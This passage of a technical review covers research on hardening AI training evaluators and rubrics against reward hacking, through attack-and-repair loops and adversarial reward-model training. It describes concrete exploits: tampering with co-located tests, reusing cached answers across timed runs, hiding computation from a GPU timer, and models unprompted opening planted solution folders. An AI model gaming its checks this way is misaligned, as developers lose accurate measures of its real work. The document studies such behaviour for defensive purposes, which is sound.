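When they relaxed the round-five evaluator in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's attacks rose from 5% to 41% with documented exploits and from 0% to 61% without hints. Before the relaxation, no honest solution had passed either, so much of the evaluator's apparent robustness came from rejecting nearly everything. By round eight, the evaluator could distinguish exploits from honest solutions.

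Terminal Bench used a model as its solver and avoided such a collapse, but its honest pass rate still fell from 76% to 65%. The solver only has to find one solution that passes, so a repair can reject other legitimate solutions without anyone noticing. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that added a standard correction against overfitting.

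### Moving the evaluator out of reach

Zeng and colleagues addressed both problems in their October 2026 follow-up. Before the loop begins, an automatic step moves the scoring into a separate, fresh container. This step runs the reference solution once, records which files change, and lists the outputs that the agent should produce. Only the listed files are copied into the scoring container, so the agent cannot tamper with the software that runs the tests unless the list happens to include it. The fixer may therefore edit the list as well as the tests.

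A repair now has to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejects changes that weaken or hide the tests or alter what the task requires. Every known honest solution has to pass again. A new solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the evaluator's code has to complete the task. In one task, to build an image classifier, the repaired evaluator accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver's program needed a helper file missing from the list, so the loop rejected the repair and the fixer added the file. New honest solutions join the stored collection, so the second check becomes stricter.

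The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the small model GPT-5.6-Luna served as both hacker and fixer. Zeng and colleagues then had three stronger models attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each of three conditions. In the first, the attacker received descriptions of the eight documented exploits. In the second, it searched without hints. In the third, it could read the current evaluator's code and the list of outputs. An attack counted as successful only if it earned full reward and a judge model confirmed that it was a hack. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

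| Attacker | Documented exploits | Free search | Sight of the evaluator's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.2 → 2.3 | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 1.0 | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

This is the most direct comparison available between listed and unlisted exploits, though the documented exploits count as listed only in a loose sense. The loop never included them, but they all rely on the agent and the tests sharing a container, which separation prevents.

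Before hardening, Claude Opus 5 defeated the evaluators in almost every attempt, whether it was given the documented exploits or the evaluators' code. After hardening, it succeeded in about one in twenty attempts with the documented exploits, but twelve times as often, in most attempts, when it could read the code. A designer who tested only the known exploits would therefore greatly underestimate how often the model could still defeat the evaluators.

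Separation alone cut Opus 5's success with documented exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, but its success when it could see the code only fell from 99.3% to 96.1%. When the researchers ran the repair loop without separation, documented exploits still worked 82.0% of the time. Separation therefore stopped most documented exploits, and repeated repairs made slower progress against whatever an attacker who could see the code might find.

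After hardening, all three attackers also did worse when given the documented exploits than when given no hints. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed advice loses its relevance once the evaluator has changed. Rerunning old exploits can therefore underestimate how well even an attacker who knows nothing about the evaluator would do.

The gap is even wider on KernelBench, where they hardened 53 tasks using a somewhat different set of known exploits. Opus 5's success rate fell to zero both with these exploits and in free search, but it was still 81.1% when the model could see the code. This evaluator was a different version from the one Zhong and colleagues repaired, but the result shows that an evaluator can have a measured attack rate of zero and still be easy to defeat.

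A policy in training usually can't read its evaluator, but it receives a score for each of thousands of attempts, which gives it more to learn from than an attacker with three tries and no feedback. Anyone can also read the code of public benchmarks such as KernelBench. The third condition is therefore demanding but not unrealistic. The loop's own hacker worked under the same condition. When the researchers removed its access to the evaluator, an informed Opus 5 exploited the resulting evaluators in 91.2% of attempts instead of 63.1%.

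The 102 tasks include only those that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates before hardening do not measure how common such weaknesses are in Terminal Bench as a whole.

### One repair or many

Collecting a batch of exploits and repairing the evaluator once would take less work than repeated rounds of attack and repair. Zeng and colleagues tested this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each separated evaluator and then asking for a single repair. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

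| State of the evaluator | Documented exploits | Free search | Sight of the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 18.3 | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| One repair, with the three checks | 15.4 | 24.5 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One repair, without them | 8.8 | 18.6 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 2 rounds of the loop | 10.5 | 18.3 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 15 rounds of the loop | 5.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

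With the checks in place, just two rounds of the loop did more than a single repair based on a whole batch of attacks. Part of the full loop's advantage may come from extra computing, since it spent about six times as much on model calls as the one-time repairs. The first two rounds lowered the success rate of informed attacks by 19 points, but the last five lowered it by only 4.

Repeated attacks work better because a repair adds new code, which can have its own weaknesses. One KernelBench task asked for a faster way to compute averages. After the fixer had protected the reference program and its stored outputs, the hacker submitted a program that gave correct results during the correctness check and did almost no work during the timed runs. The fixer made the evaluator check the timed runs too. The hacker then computed the right answer once and reused it, since every timed run had the same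 input. The fixer supplied a fresh input for each run, the next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 later got past the evaluator by moving the computation to the CPU, where the evaluator's GPU timer did not register it. No batch of attacks on the original evaluator would have included the reuse of stored answers, because much cruder methods still worked at that stage.

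Repeating the repair matters less when the weaknesses are simple and many tasks share them. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 256 coding tasks whose evaluators had eight kinds of weakness. Without any repair, 36.9% of the model's attempts during training were hacks. Repairing each task once before training, without sharing fixes between tasks, fixed only nine tasks, and the rate was 37.2%. When the one-time repair also copied each fix to similar tasks, it fixed 192 tasks, and the rate fell to 0.05%. Continuous repair during training, also with shared fixes, fixed all 256 tasks, and the rate was 0.06%.

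Sharing the fixes affected the hacking rate in that experiment far more than the timing of the repairs did. The one-time repair left a quarter of the tasks open to hacking, but Lu and colleagues think hacking there never became common enough for training to reinforce it. That may depend on the length of the run, which was 160 training steps. The model with continuous repair later solved slightly more new tasks within eight tries (46.7% against 41.7%), although the margins of error overlap.

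Timing matters more for exploits that appear only after training begins. Lu and colleagues prepared 32 further tasks in which the agent could not touch the evaluator, but the tests covered only two or three examples. During training, the policy learned formulas that fit those examples and failed elsewhere. In one task, the correct answer to both examples was 1, so the policy returned 1 for a whole family of inputs. Isolating the evaluator fixed none of these tasks because the agent already could not touch it. Running the policy's passing solutions on new inputs, and adding tests for inputs on which they disagreed, reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

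AI developers also use repeated repair. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model trained partly on coding tasks, describes a hack agent that probed the training environments again after each round of fixes. The developers continued until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment, and they also audited the model throughout training. Like a "robust" label, their stopping rule is limited because it depends on what that agent could find.

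### Running the repairs

These loops rely on models to judge whether a repair is sound. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked such judgments by running the code. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a real bug in an open-source Python project and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. Each task has a correct solution written by the project's developers. A repair test is useful only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it, and a computer can check both conditions.

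Most of the repair tests failed the first condition. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote 111 tests to block known exploits. Running them gave a clear result for 105, and 65 of those (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. The causes were ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing a module from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of what a function is supposed to do.

A judge model did not reliably catch the failures. In a run without the execution check, it labeled seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, meaning that the new tests blocked every known exploit, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs. Across all runs, execution could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and only 31 of them were correct. Filtering out tests that rejected the correct solution did not solve the problem, because many of the remaining tests also accepted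 the exploit. No version of the procedure repaired more than two of the eight tasks, although a bookkeeping error caused some of the later runs to target the wrong exploits.

Eight tasks and one older model are a small basis for estimating a general failure rate. Rajan had much better results in a later, larger audit that required every test to meet both conditions. In a public set of training data, Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had rewarded, and produced verified tests against 290 of them. Each of these tests is known to stop one particular wrong fix, but that doesn't establish whether the task accepts others.

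Lu and colleagues apply both conditions automatically, which also protects against false alarms. If a detector mistakes an honest solution for an exploit, a repair has to reject that solution while accepting other honest ones, and an evaluator that treats correct solutions alike cannot do both. In their experiments, the detector raised 448 such false alarms, and the two conditions blocked every resulting repair. Applying the conditions automatically is possible for programs because anyone can run them. With a written rubric, a model still has to judge both the exploit and the honest answer.

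### How the attacker affects the measurement

Rajan also measured how many of the 49 tasks accept a wrong solution in the first place. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct solution, and proposed up to three patches. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct solution on at least one input. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt and tests, the count was 28, 29 and 28 in three runs, an average of 57.8%, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run.

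Different behaviour can be correct, since a bug can have more than one valid fix. A stricter count that includes only differences on inputs the bug report describes gives 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one, so the ratio between the two attackers stays about the same.

The result also depends on what the attacker knows. Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the tasks with the excerpt from the correct solution, but only 32.0% without it. Without the excerpt, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

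All these attackers had instructions to cheat. In normal use, the rate of hacking also depends on how inclined the model is to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the solution and the tests in an administrative folder in each of 89 tasks, equally accessible in every run, and recorded which models opened them. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6-Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning not to exploit weaknesses lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini. Roth and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because they cannot detect exploits other than the ones they planted.

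An attacking model can miss faults that a simpler test finds. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a set of scientific tasks for up to an hour each, and its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished. In a separate test of 40 of the benchmark's evaluators, a script corrupted correct outputs in known ways, for example by rescaling numbers or deleting values. Five evaluators accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the requested locations were missing. Sonnet had finished four of the five tasks these evaluators scored, and it got zero on all four.

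An attack rate near zero therefore depends on the attacker as well as the evaluator. Rajan recommends repeating the runs and naming the attacker whenever a rate is reported. The results from Zeng and colleagues suggest also reporting what the attacker could see and whether it searched again after the last repair. A statistical bound on how often attacks might still succeed, calculated from a series of failed attacks, applies only to further attempts by the same attacker under the same conditions.

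## Repairing written rubrics by repeated attack

Many tasks, such as writing a referral letter or advising on a contract, have no tests that a computer can run, so developers often reward a policy with a written rubric instead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this reward as a weighted sum of the scores a judge model gives the answer on each criterion. In the systems below, the judge only decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and full marks equal 1.

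For example, a medical rubric might give 8 points for the right diagnosis and 6 for the right dose, and deduct 5 for a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer with the right diagnosis, the wrong dose and the dangerous combination scores (8 − 5)/14, or about 0.21.

Such a rubric can lack a criterion it needs, or contain a criterion worded so loosely that a poor answer meets it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from rubrics written by language models. In the first, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. In the second, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition contains, so a wrong definition passes. The first rubric needs another criterion, and the second needs the correct definition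 written into the existing criterion.

An attack-and-repair loop, like those used for program checks, can search for both kinds of fault, but models have to judge the results.

### Testing a rubric with a useless answer

In Recursive Reward Improvement, a system by Dai and colleagues, a language model writes both the training tasks and their rubrics. Before the policy trains on a task, the system compares an adversary's useless answer with an honest one written without seeing the rubric. The adversary may restate the request, reuse the rubric's vocabulary and recommend seeing a specialist, but it may not invent facts or include anything that requires knowledge or reasoning.

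A rubric passes without repair only if the honest answer beats the exploit by at least 0.20 and scores between 0.15 and 0.92. The score range excludes rubrics that almost no answer can satisfy and rubrics that leave little to learn. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics were exploitable.

When a rubric fails, a model rewrites both the task and the rubric. Sometimes the task is the problem, as when the right answer is "no such threshold exists", which anyone can assert without knowing any medicine. A fresh adversary then attacks the new version, and its answer is compared with a fresh honest one. The loop accepts a rewrite if it lowers the exploit lead by at least 0.15. If neither of two attempts does, the loop adopts the one that lowered the lead more, or keeps the old version if neither lowered it. Every task then enters training, even if the adversary still beats its rubric.

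A second kind of repair happens during training and uses the policy's own answers. The policy writes eight answers to each task, and a referee model ranks them without seeing the rubric. If the highest-scoring answer is not among the referee's top-ranked answers, and one of those scored at least 0.15 lower, the loop treats the high-scoring answer as an exploit and the lower-scoring one as the honest answer. A repair model then proposes up to five new criteria, and the judge applies each one to both answers. A criterion that awards points is kept only if the honest answer alone meets it, and one that deducts points is kept only if the exploit alone meets it.

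One task asked for a teaching summary about collarbone injuries in adolescents. On a rubric worth 19 points, the exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47. The rubric gave credit for mentioning the clinical significance of a missed backward displacement. The repair added 6 points for reporting that roughly 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest, which only the better answer reported. If 0.47 represents 9 of the 19 points, the exploit now scores 19/25 = 0.76 and the better answer 15/25 = 0.60. The exploit still scores higher, but its lead drops from 0.53 to 0.16.

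### A shrinking lead and a steady supply of exploits

Across 2,796 tasks rewritten before training, the mean exploit lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01. But when the adversary attacked rubrics that had received their first patch during training, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%).

The two figures come from different stages, but they would be compatible even if they described the same rubrics. The lead is how far the exploit is ahead, and the count is how often the adversary wins, which happens unless the honest answer is at least 0.20 ahead. An exploit that trails by 0.10 therefore still counts as a success. Of the 2,796 rewritten tasks, the honest answer led on 33%, up from 0.1%, but it led by at least 0.20 on only 22%. The adversary still won on the other 78%, usually by much less than before.

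The figure of 0.01 probably makes the adopted rubrics look somewhat more robust than they are. The loop adopts a rewrite because the fresh attack on it did badly, and some of those attacks may have been poor attempts. Attacking each adopted rubric once more would give a fairer estimate.

Training on these imperfect rubrics still helped. On HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics physicians wrote, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 0.506 when the system adapted its tasks and rubrics without an adversary, and 0.533 with one. One likely reason is the smaller lead, since training strongly reinforces an exploit that leads by 0.43 but barely reinforces one that leads by 0.01. The policy also never sees the rubric, so it can find many of the adversary's deliberate exploits only by chance. Finally, the repaired rubrics left more to learn. On the same tasks, the policy's average reward fell from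 0.71 to 0.55 after patching, and the missing points now depended on specific facts.

However, the adversary added only 2.7 points. Adapting the tasks and rubrics without it had already raised the score by 8.2 points, from 0.424. The extra gain came from the harder half of the benchmark, where the score rose from 0.370 to 0.427. Judging from the overall averages, the other half stayed at about 0.65.

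To help prevent the same faults from recurring, the loop also keeps a memo of known exploits for the model that writes the rubrics. In one run, the memo went through 17 versions. The final version rules out verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and calls for claims that are either true or false. A memo could reduce the exploit lead without closing any loophole, by making rubrics so easy that honest answers catch up. The loop therefore penalizes a memo if honest answers score more than 0.02 higher than they did under the first version.

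### What the policy's own exploits looked like

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 exploit cases during training and had GPT-5.5 sort them into categories. Each case is a pair of the policy's answers on which the rubric and the referee disagreed. The table gives the percentage in each category.

| What went wrong | Medicine | Finance and law | Expert reports | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong or unsafe content | 33 | 39 | 22 | 33 |
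| Loosely worded criterion | 35 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| Nothing: the "honest" answer was no better | 12 | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Criterion wrong, outdated or arbitrary | 9 | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| Demand for evidence the judge cannot check | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| No credit for content the task requires | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the largest category, the answer earns its points but also contains an error that no criterion covers. One report on entering a new market treated the entire market as the company's own revenue and recommended immediate entry. It scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the better report, because the rubric checked only whether the market's size was calculated correctly.

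Good answers can also lose points when a rubric is loosely worded. Two interchangeable medical notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the rubric's term for a body part and the other used an accepted synonym. Other criteria were faulty. A finance rubric used an outdated tax rate, so the answer with the current rate lost points. Another rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question for which no such studies exist. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, and one that said there were none scored 0.14.

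The division between the two largest categories, missing penalties and loose wording, is uncertain. The sorting model had to choose the first category that applied, and its instructions listed missing penalties first. In about two thirds of the cases in each category, it named the other as its second choice.

The adversary used before training cannot find many of these exploits, because it writes empty answers and is not allowed to invent anything. The policy's exploits usually added content, some of it wrong. A rubric can therefore give an empty answer a very low score and still reward a detailed answer that contains a dangerous error. The repairs during training cover more exploits because they start from what the policy wrote. *Rubricon* (2026) gives its attacker more freedom by asking for the weakest plausible answer that meets every criterion and allowing subtly misleading framing where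 the rubric permits it.

The repairs also address missing penalties only indirectly. In the run with the 9-billion-parameter policy, 1,175 of the 1,451 accepted criteria (81%) awarded points and only 276 deducted them. According to Dai and colleagues, a repair usually requires the correct statement in place of the wrong one. But an answer that contains the correct statement and a separate dangerous error would still earn the new points.

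### Attacks that remember earlier attacks

Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, also repairs rubrics before training, but it defines a successful attack differently. The attacker writes an answer and names a serious defect in it. The attack succeeds only if a verifier model first finds that the answer meets every criterion, and a quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, then confirms that the defect is really there and substantially harms the answer.

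A repair must also pass two checks. The verifier must find that the answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewing model must confirm that the new criteria detect the defect without damaging the valid ones. The reviewer also checks that each criterion covers a single requirement, contains the facts needed to judge it, and does not overlap with the others.

The system keeps a memory of past attacks, their outcomes and the accepted repairs. The attacker uses it to choose what to try next, and the repair model uses it to avoid undoing earlier fixes. However, the system can accept a repair without having the verifier regrade the earlier exploits.

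RubricArmor stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair. It stops early on more than half of the rubrics. The attacks in those last three rounds may have failed, but they may also have succeeded and the proposed repairs did not pass, so an early stop does not show that a rubric is robust.

The repair condition is also weaker than Dai's margin. An answer that fails one of five equally weighted criteria still scores 0.8. RubricArmor does not compare that score with an honest answer's score, so training could reinforce the exploit if honest answers score lower.

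Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They measured how often a rubric gave that answer the higher score, and the table shows this accuracy averaged across all nine.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric written once, without repair | 70.11 |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no answer | 71.69 |
| Attacker writes an answer without deliberate defects | 72.80 |
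| Best competing method | 73.97 |
| RubricArmor | 77.09 |

The deliberately bad answer seems to matter most. Without it, RubricArmor does slightly worse than the best competing method, which refines criteria by comparing good answers. But this version of RubricArmor also drops the quality judge, so the 4.29-point difference reflects both changes. Longer rubrics do not explain the gain, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

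These accuracies do not show how well the rubrics resist attack, because nobody wrote the answer pairs to exploit them. A rubric can rank ordinary answers correctly and still give full marks to an answer that a new attacker designs for it. Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the repaired rubrics and got the best result on 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage held in every comparison that controlled for length or style, which suggests that the models were not just padding their answers. These results are useful evidence about training but only indirect evidence about exploits.

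### Rubrics that learn alongside the policy

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. At each training step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward for each answer is that answer's average score across the rubrics.

The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts. It rises when the rubric spreads the answers' scores widely, when the criteria cover different subjects, when the rubric resembles one prepared in advance, and when the policy can use the rubric to improve its answers. This reward is meant to keep rubrics useful as the policy gets better, because the policy cannot learn from a rubric that gives every answer full marks.

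No model in this process deliberately writes an exploit, although Ding and colleagues call it adversarial. The reward for spreading scores also doesn't depend on which answer scores higher. If a rubric gives a good answer 0.9 and an exploit 0.1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and swapping them leaves it unchanged. The prepared rubric therefore has to determine which answer should score higher.

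Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with and without the prepared rubrics as a guide. On a hard medical benchmark from the same family as the training data, its score rose from 22.5% of the available points before training to 36.6% with the guide and 34.0% without it. On a medical benchmark it had not trained on, its score rose from 56.0% to 60.5% with the guide but fell to 41.7% without it. The missing guide may not be the only cause of that fall, because training directly on the fixed, prepared rubrics also lowered the score, to 42.2%. Each result comes from a single run.

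Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with their own implementation of EvoRubrics. It scored 0.493 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 0.533 for their full system and 0.506 for the version without an adversary. They did not tune the settings of any method.

### When the judge decides what an exploit is

All three systems rely on a model to judge which answers are good. *ImpossibleRubrics* measured how much the choice of model can matter. Each of its unanswerable tasks comes with a certificate listing the claims the evidence permits. An attack counts as an exploit if it scores at least as high as an honest answer and a separate model rules that it violates the certificate. Attackers exploited the rubrics of eleven models on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model.

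The study then took 45 harder tasks, kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, and changed only the model that judged violations. The exploit rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-Sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, so the models differed in how strictly they judged violations. A repair loop would have fixed 15 rubrics with Opus as the judge and 34 with GPT-5.6-Sol. The study could not establish which model was right.

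Rubrics that followed the certificates, which precisely describe a known trap, were exploited on none of the 45 tasks. General advice helped much less. When the instructions told three models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence but did not identify the trap, attackers still exploited 22%, 36% and 49% of the rubrics. The zero result is partly circular, though, because the same certificate guided the rubric and defined what counted as a violation.

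A judge can also mistake good work for an exploit. In 17% of Dai's cases, the supposedly honest answer was no better than the supposed exploit. In one tax case, the referee preferred an answer that used a wrong threshold from a web page to one that was labelled an exploit but had calculated the figures correctly. A repair based on that pair could add a criterion that rewards the wrong threshold, and the criterion would be kept because it favours the referee's choice. In the finance and law runs, the share of such pairs rose from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in the second.

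Running the code guards against such false alarms in programs. But two equally good essays always differ in some way, and a model can write a criterion about that difference.

During attacks and repairs, Dai and colleagues tell the judge to give no credit for hedging or for merely addressing a topic, but they omit this instruction during training. The exploit lead of 0.01 therefore comes from a stricter judge than the one that rewards the policy, and vague answers may do better in training than the repairs suggest.

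Asking several models for their opinion does not necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation during training but did not eliminate it.

There is also evidence that a loop can work with an imperfect judge. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues used the same frozen 9-billion-parameter model to write the tasks, attack the rubrics, repair them and judge the answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then graded the trained policy against the physicians' rubrics. The policy scored 0.475, compared with 0.352 for a policy trained on generated tasks without any adaptation or repair. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole system and does not isolate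 the effect of the attacks.

Dai and colleagues recommend verifying a suspected exploit before repairing the rubric. They also suggest running the arithmetic behind a criterion, or looking up the rule it cites, instead of trusting the model that wrote the criterion. These checks would catch outdated tax rates and wrong totals, but someone would still have to judge whether a letter is clear or a recommendation is sensible.

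## Training a learned reward model against an adversary

Unlike a rubric, a learned reward model has no criteria that a designer can rewrite to repair it. Designers usually change what it rewards by training it on different examples, which an adversary can supply.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model R learns to score the chosen answer higher. The standard method, which follows a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)). Here x is the prompt, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

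loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer)).

If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change it. It also covers only the answers that people compared. A policy in training soon writes answers unlike those, and the loss doesn't control how the reward model scores them.

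### The minimax objective

The remedy is to let an adversary choose the answers on which the reward model does worst, and to train the reward model on them. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) writes this as a game over a single quantity:

min over R, max over π, of the average of [R(x, answer from π) − R(x, reference answer)].

The adversary π is a policy trained to maximize the quantity, while the reward model is trained to minimize it. If π writes exploits and the reference answers are honest, the quantity in brackets is the exploit lead. In practice, the paper replaces the difference with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the reference answer as chosen and the policy's answer as rejected, because this makes training more stable. The policy and the reward model are trained alternately, with one held fixed while the other is updated.

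The game needs two constraints. First, the reward model must keep predicting the original human comparisons. Otherwise it could bring the exploit lead to zero by giving every answer the same score, just as an evaluator could by rejecting everything. The comparisons serve the same purpose as the honest pass rate does for a test suite. Second, the policy must stay close to the model it started from, so that it doesn't collapse into repeating one high-scoring text.

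*Adversarial Preference Optimization* was meant to save on human labels, and it uses the ordinary policy as the adversary. Every answer the policy writes counts as worse than the reference answer, even when it is just as good. Later methods try harder to establish that the adversary's answer is bad. (A different family of methods leaves the reward models alone and optimizes the policy against the worst of them.)

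An exact solution to the inner maximization would cover every strategy in the set of permitted policies, listed or not, but nobody can compute one for language models. Researchers instead train one adversary, from one starting point, for a limited number of steps, so the reward model learns only from what that adversary finds.

### Why the evaluator has to move first

The order of play also matters, as Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their game, a verifier with limited abilities must answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and a more powerful prover always argues for "yes". In a good outcome, some prover can convince the verifier whenever "yes" is right, and no prover can do so when "yes" is wrong. Anil and colleagues worked out which orders of play lead to this outcome.

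| Order of play | Does an equilibrium guarantee reliable checking? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the question, then the prover responds | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | No, but reliable checking is one possible equilibrium | The verifier ignores all proofs |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the question | No | The prover hides all information |
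| Verifier sees the question before committing | No | The verifier just gives the known answer |

The prover should not go first, because its best strategy would then be to send messages that give the verifier no information. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose "yes" is right half the time. If the prover's messages differ between true and false cases, a verifier that moves second will learn the difference and answer "no" in the false cases. The prover's loss is then 0 in the true cases but grows without limit in the false ones. If all messages look alike, the verifier can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of 50% each time, and the prover's loss is a steady 0.69.

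When the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule that works even against the prover's best response. This is the Stackelberg order again, with the evaluator as leader. An evaluator fitted to the behavior of one finished policy has not been shown to work against a best response.

High accuracy during training isn't good evidence either, because the verifier may have learned to recognize an incidental feature of this prover's false messages instead of checking them. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover against it. In one task, the verifier could look at only part of a small image and needed the prover to point to a plus sign of the right colour. The adversarially trained verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims, while a verifier trained only with helpful provers accepted all of them.

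*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems, which leading models mastered long ago. A single prover model is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each round trains a new verifier on a mixture of solutions from all earlier provers, so that it doesn't forget their tricks.

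Over five rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training steps to find a convincing wrong solution, including separately trained provers with reward formulas that the verifier's training had not used. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some attacks still succeeded until round 4. When it had a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they may also have chosen unsuitable settings.

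In one variant, which put more weight on the sneaky prover's solutions being wrong than on their being convincing, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier no longer rose consistently. Kirchner and colleagues think that the two prover roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning anything about correctness.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, though people working under a time limit found its solutions much easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form.

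### Finding exploits with a second reward model

In all these games, an answer key determines which solutions are wrong. Most tasks that need a reward model have no answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace it with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that the target model R₁ scores highly and the other model R₂ scores very low. The adversary is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward for an answer is

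R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the threshold T(x), and

R₁ − C if it is not.

The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that missing the threshold is always the worst outcome. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The table shows invented scores with λ = 10 and a threshold of zero.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Above the threshold? |
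|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that fools only R₁ | 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 | Yes |
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | −9 | Yes |
| Exploit that fools both models | 2 | 2 | −18 | Yes |
| Nonsense that fools neither | −3 | −3 | 27 | No |

Without the threshold, the adversary would get a higher reward for nonsense than for a real exploit. In a test where a large reward model served as the ground truth, removing the threshold cut the attack success rate from 93% to zero. Giving both reward models equal weight cut it to 16%.

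The third row shows the method's main weakness. An exploit that scores highly on both reward models earns the adversary less than a good answer does, so training steers the adversary away from it. Such exploits are probably common. In the test just mentioned, the two models learned from the same comparisons in different orders, so if the people making those comparisons tended to prefer long or flattering answers, both models would have learned to reward them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can miss errors that the reward models share.

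After training the adversary, they keep an answer only if R₁ scores it above the threshold and the gap R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each answer they keep becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, and the chosen answer is an ordinary one that R₁ scored above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

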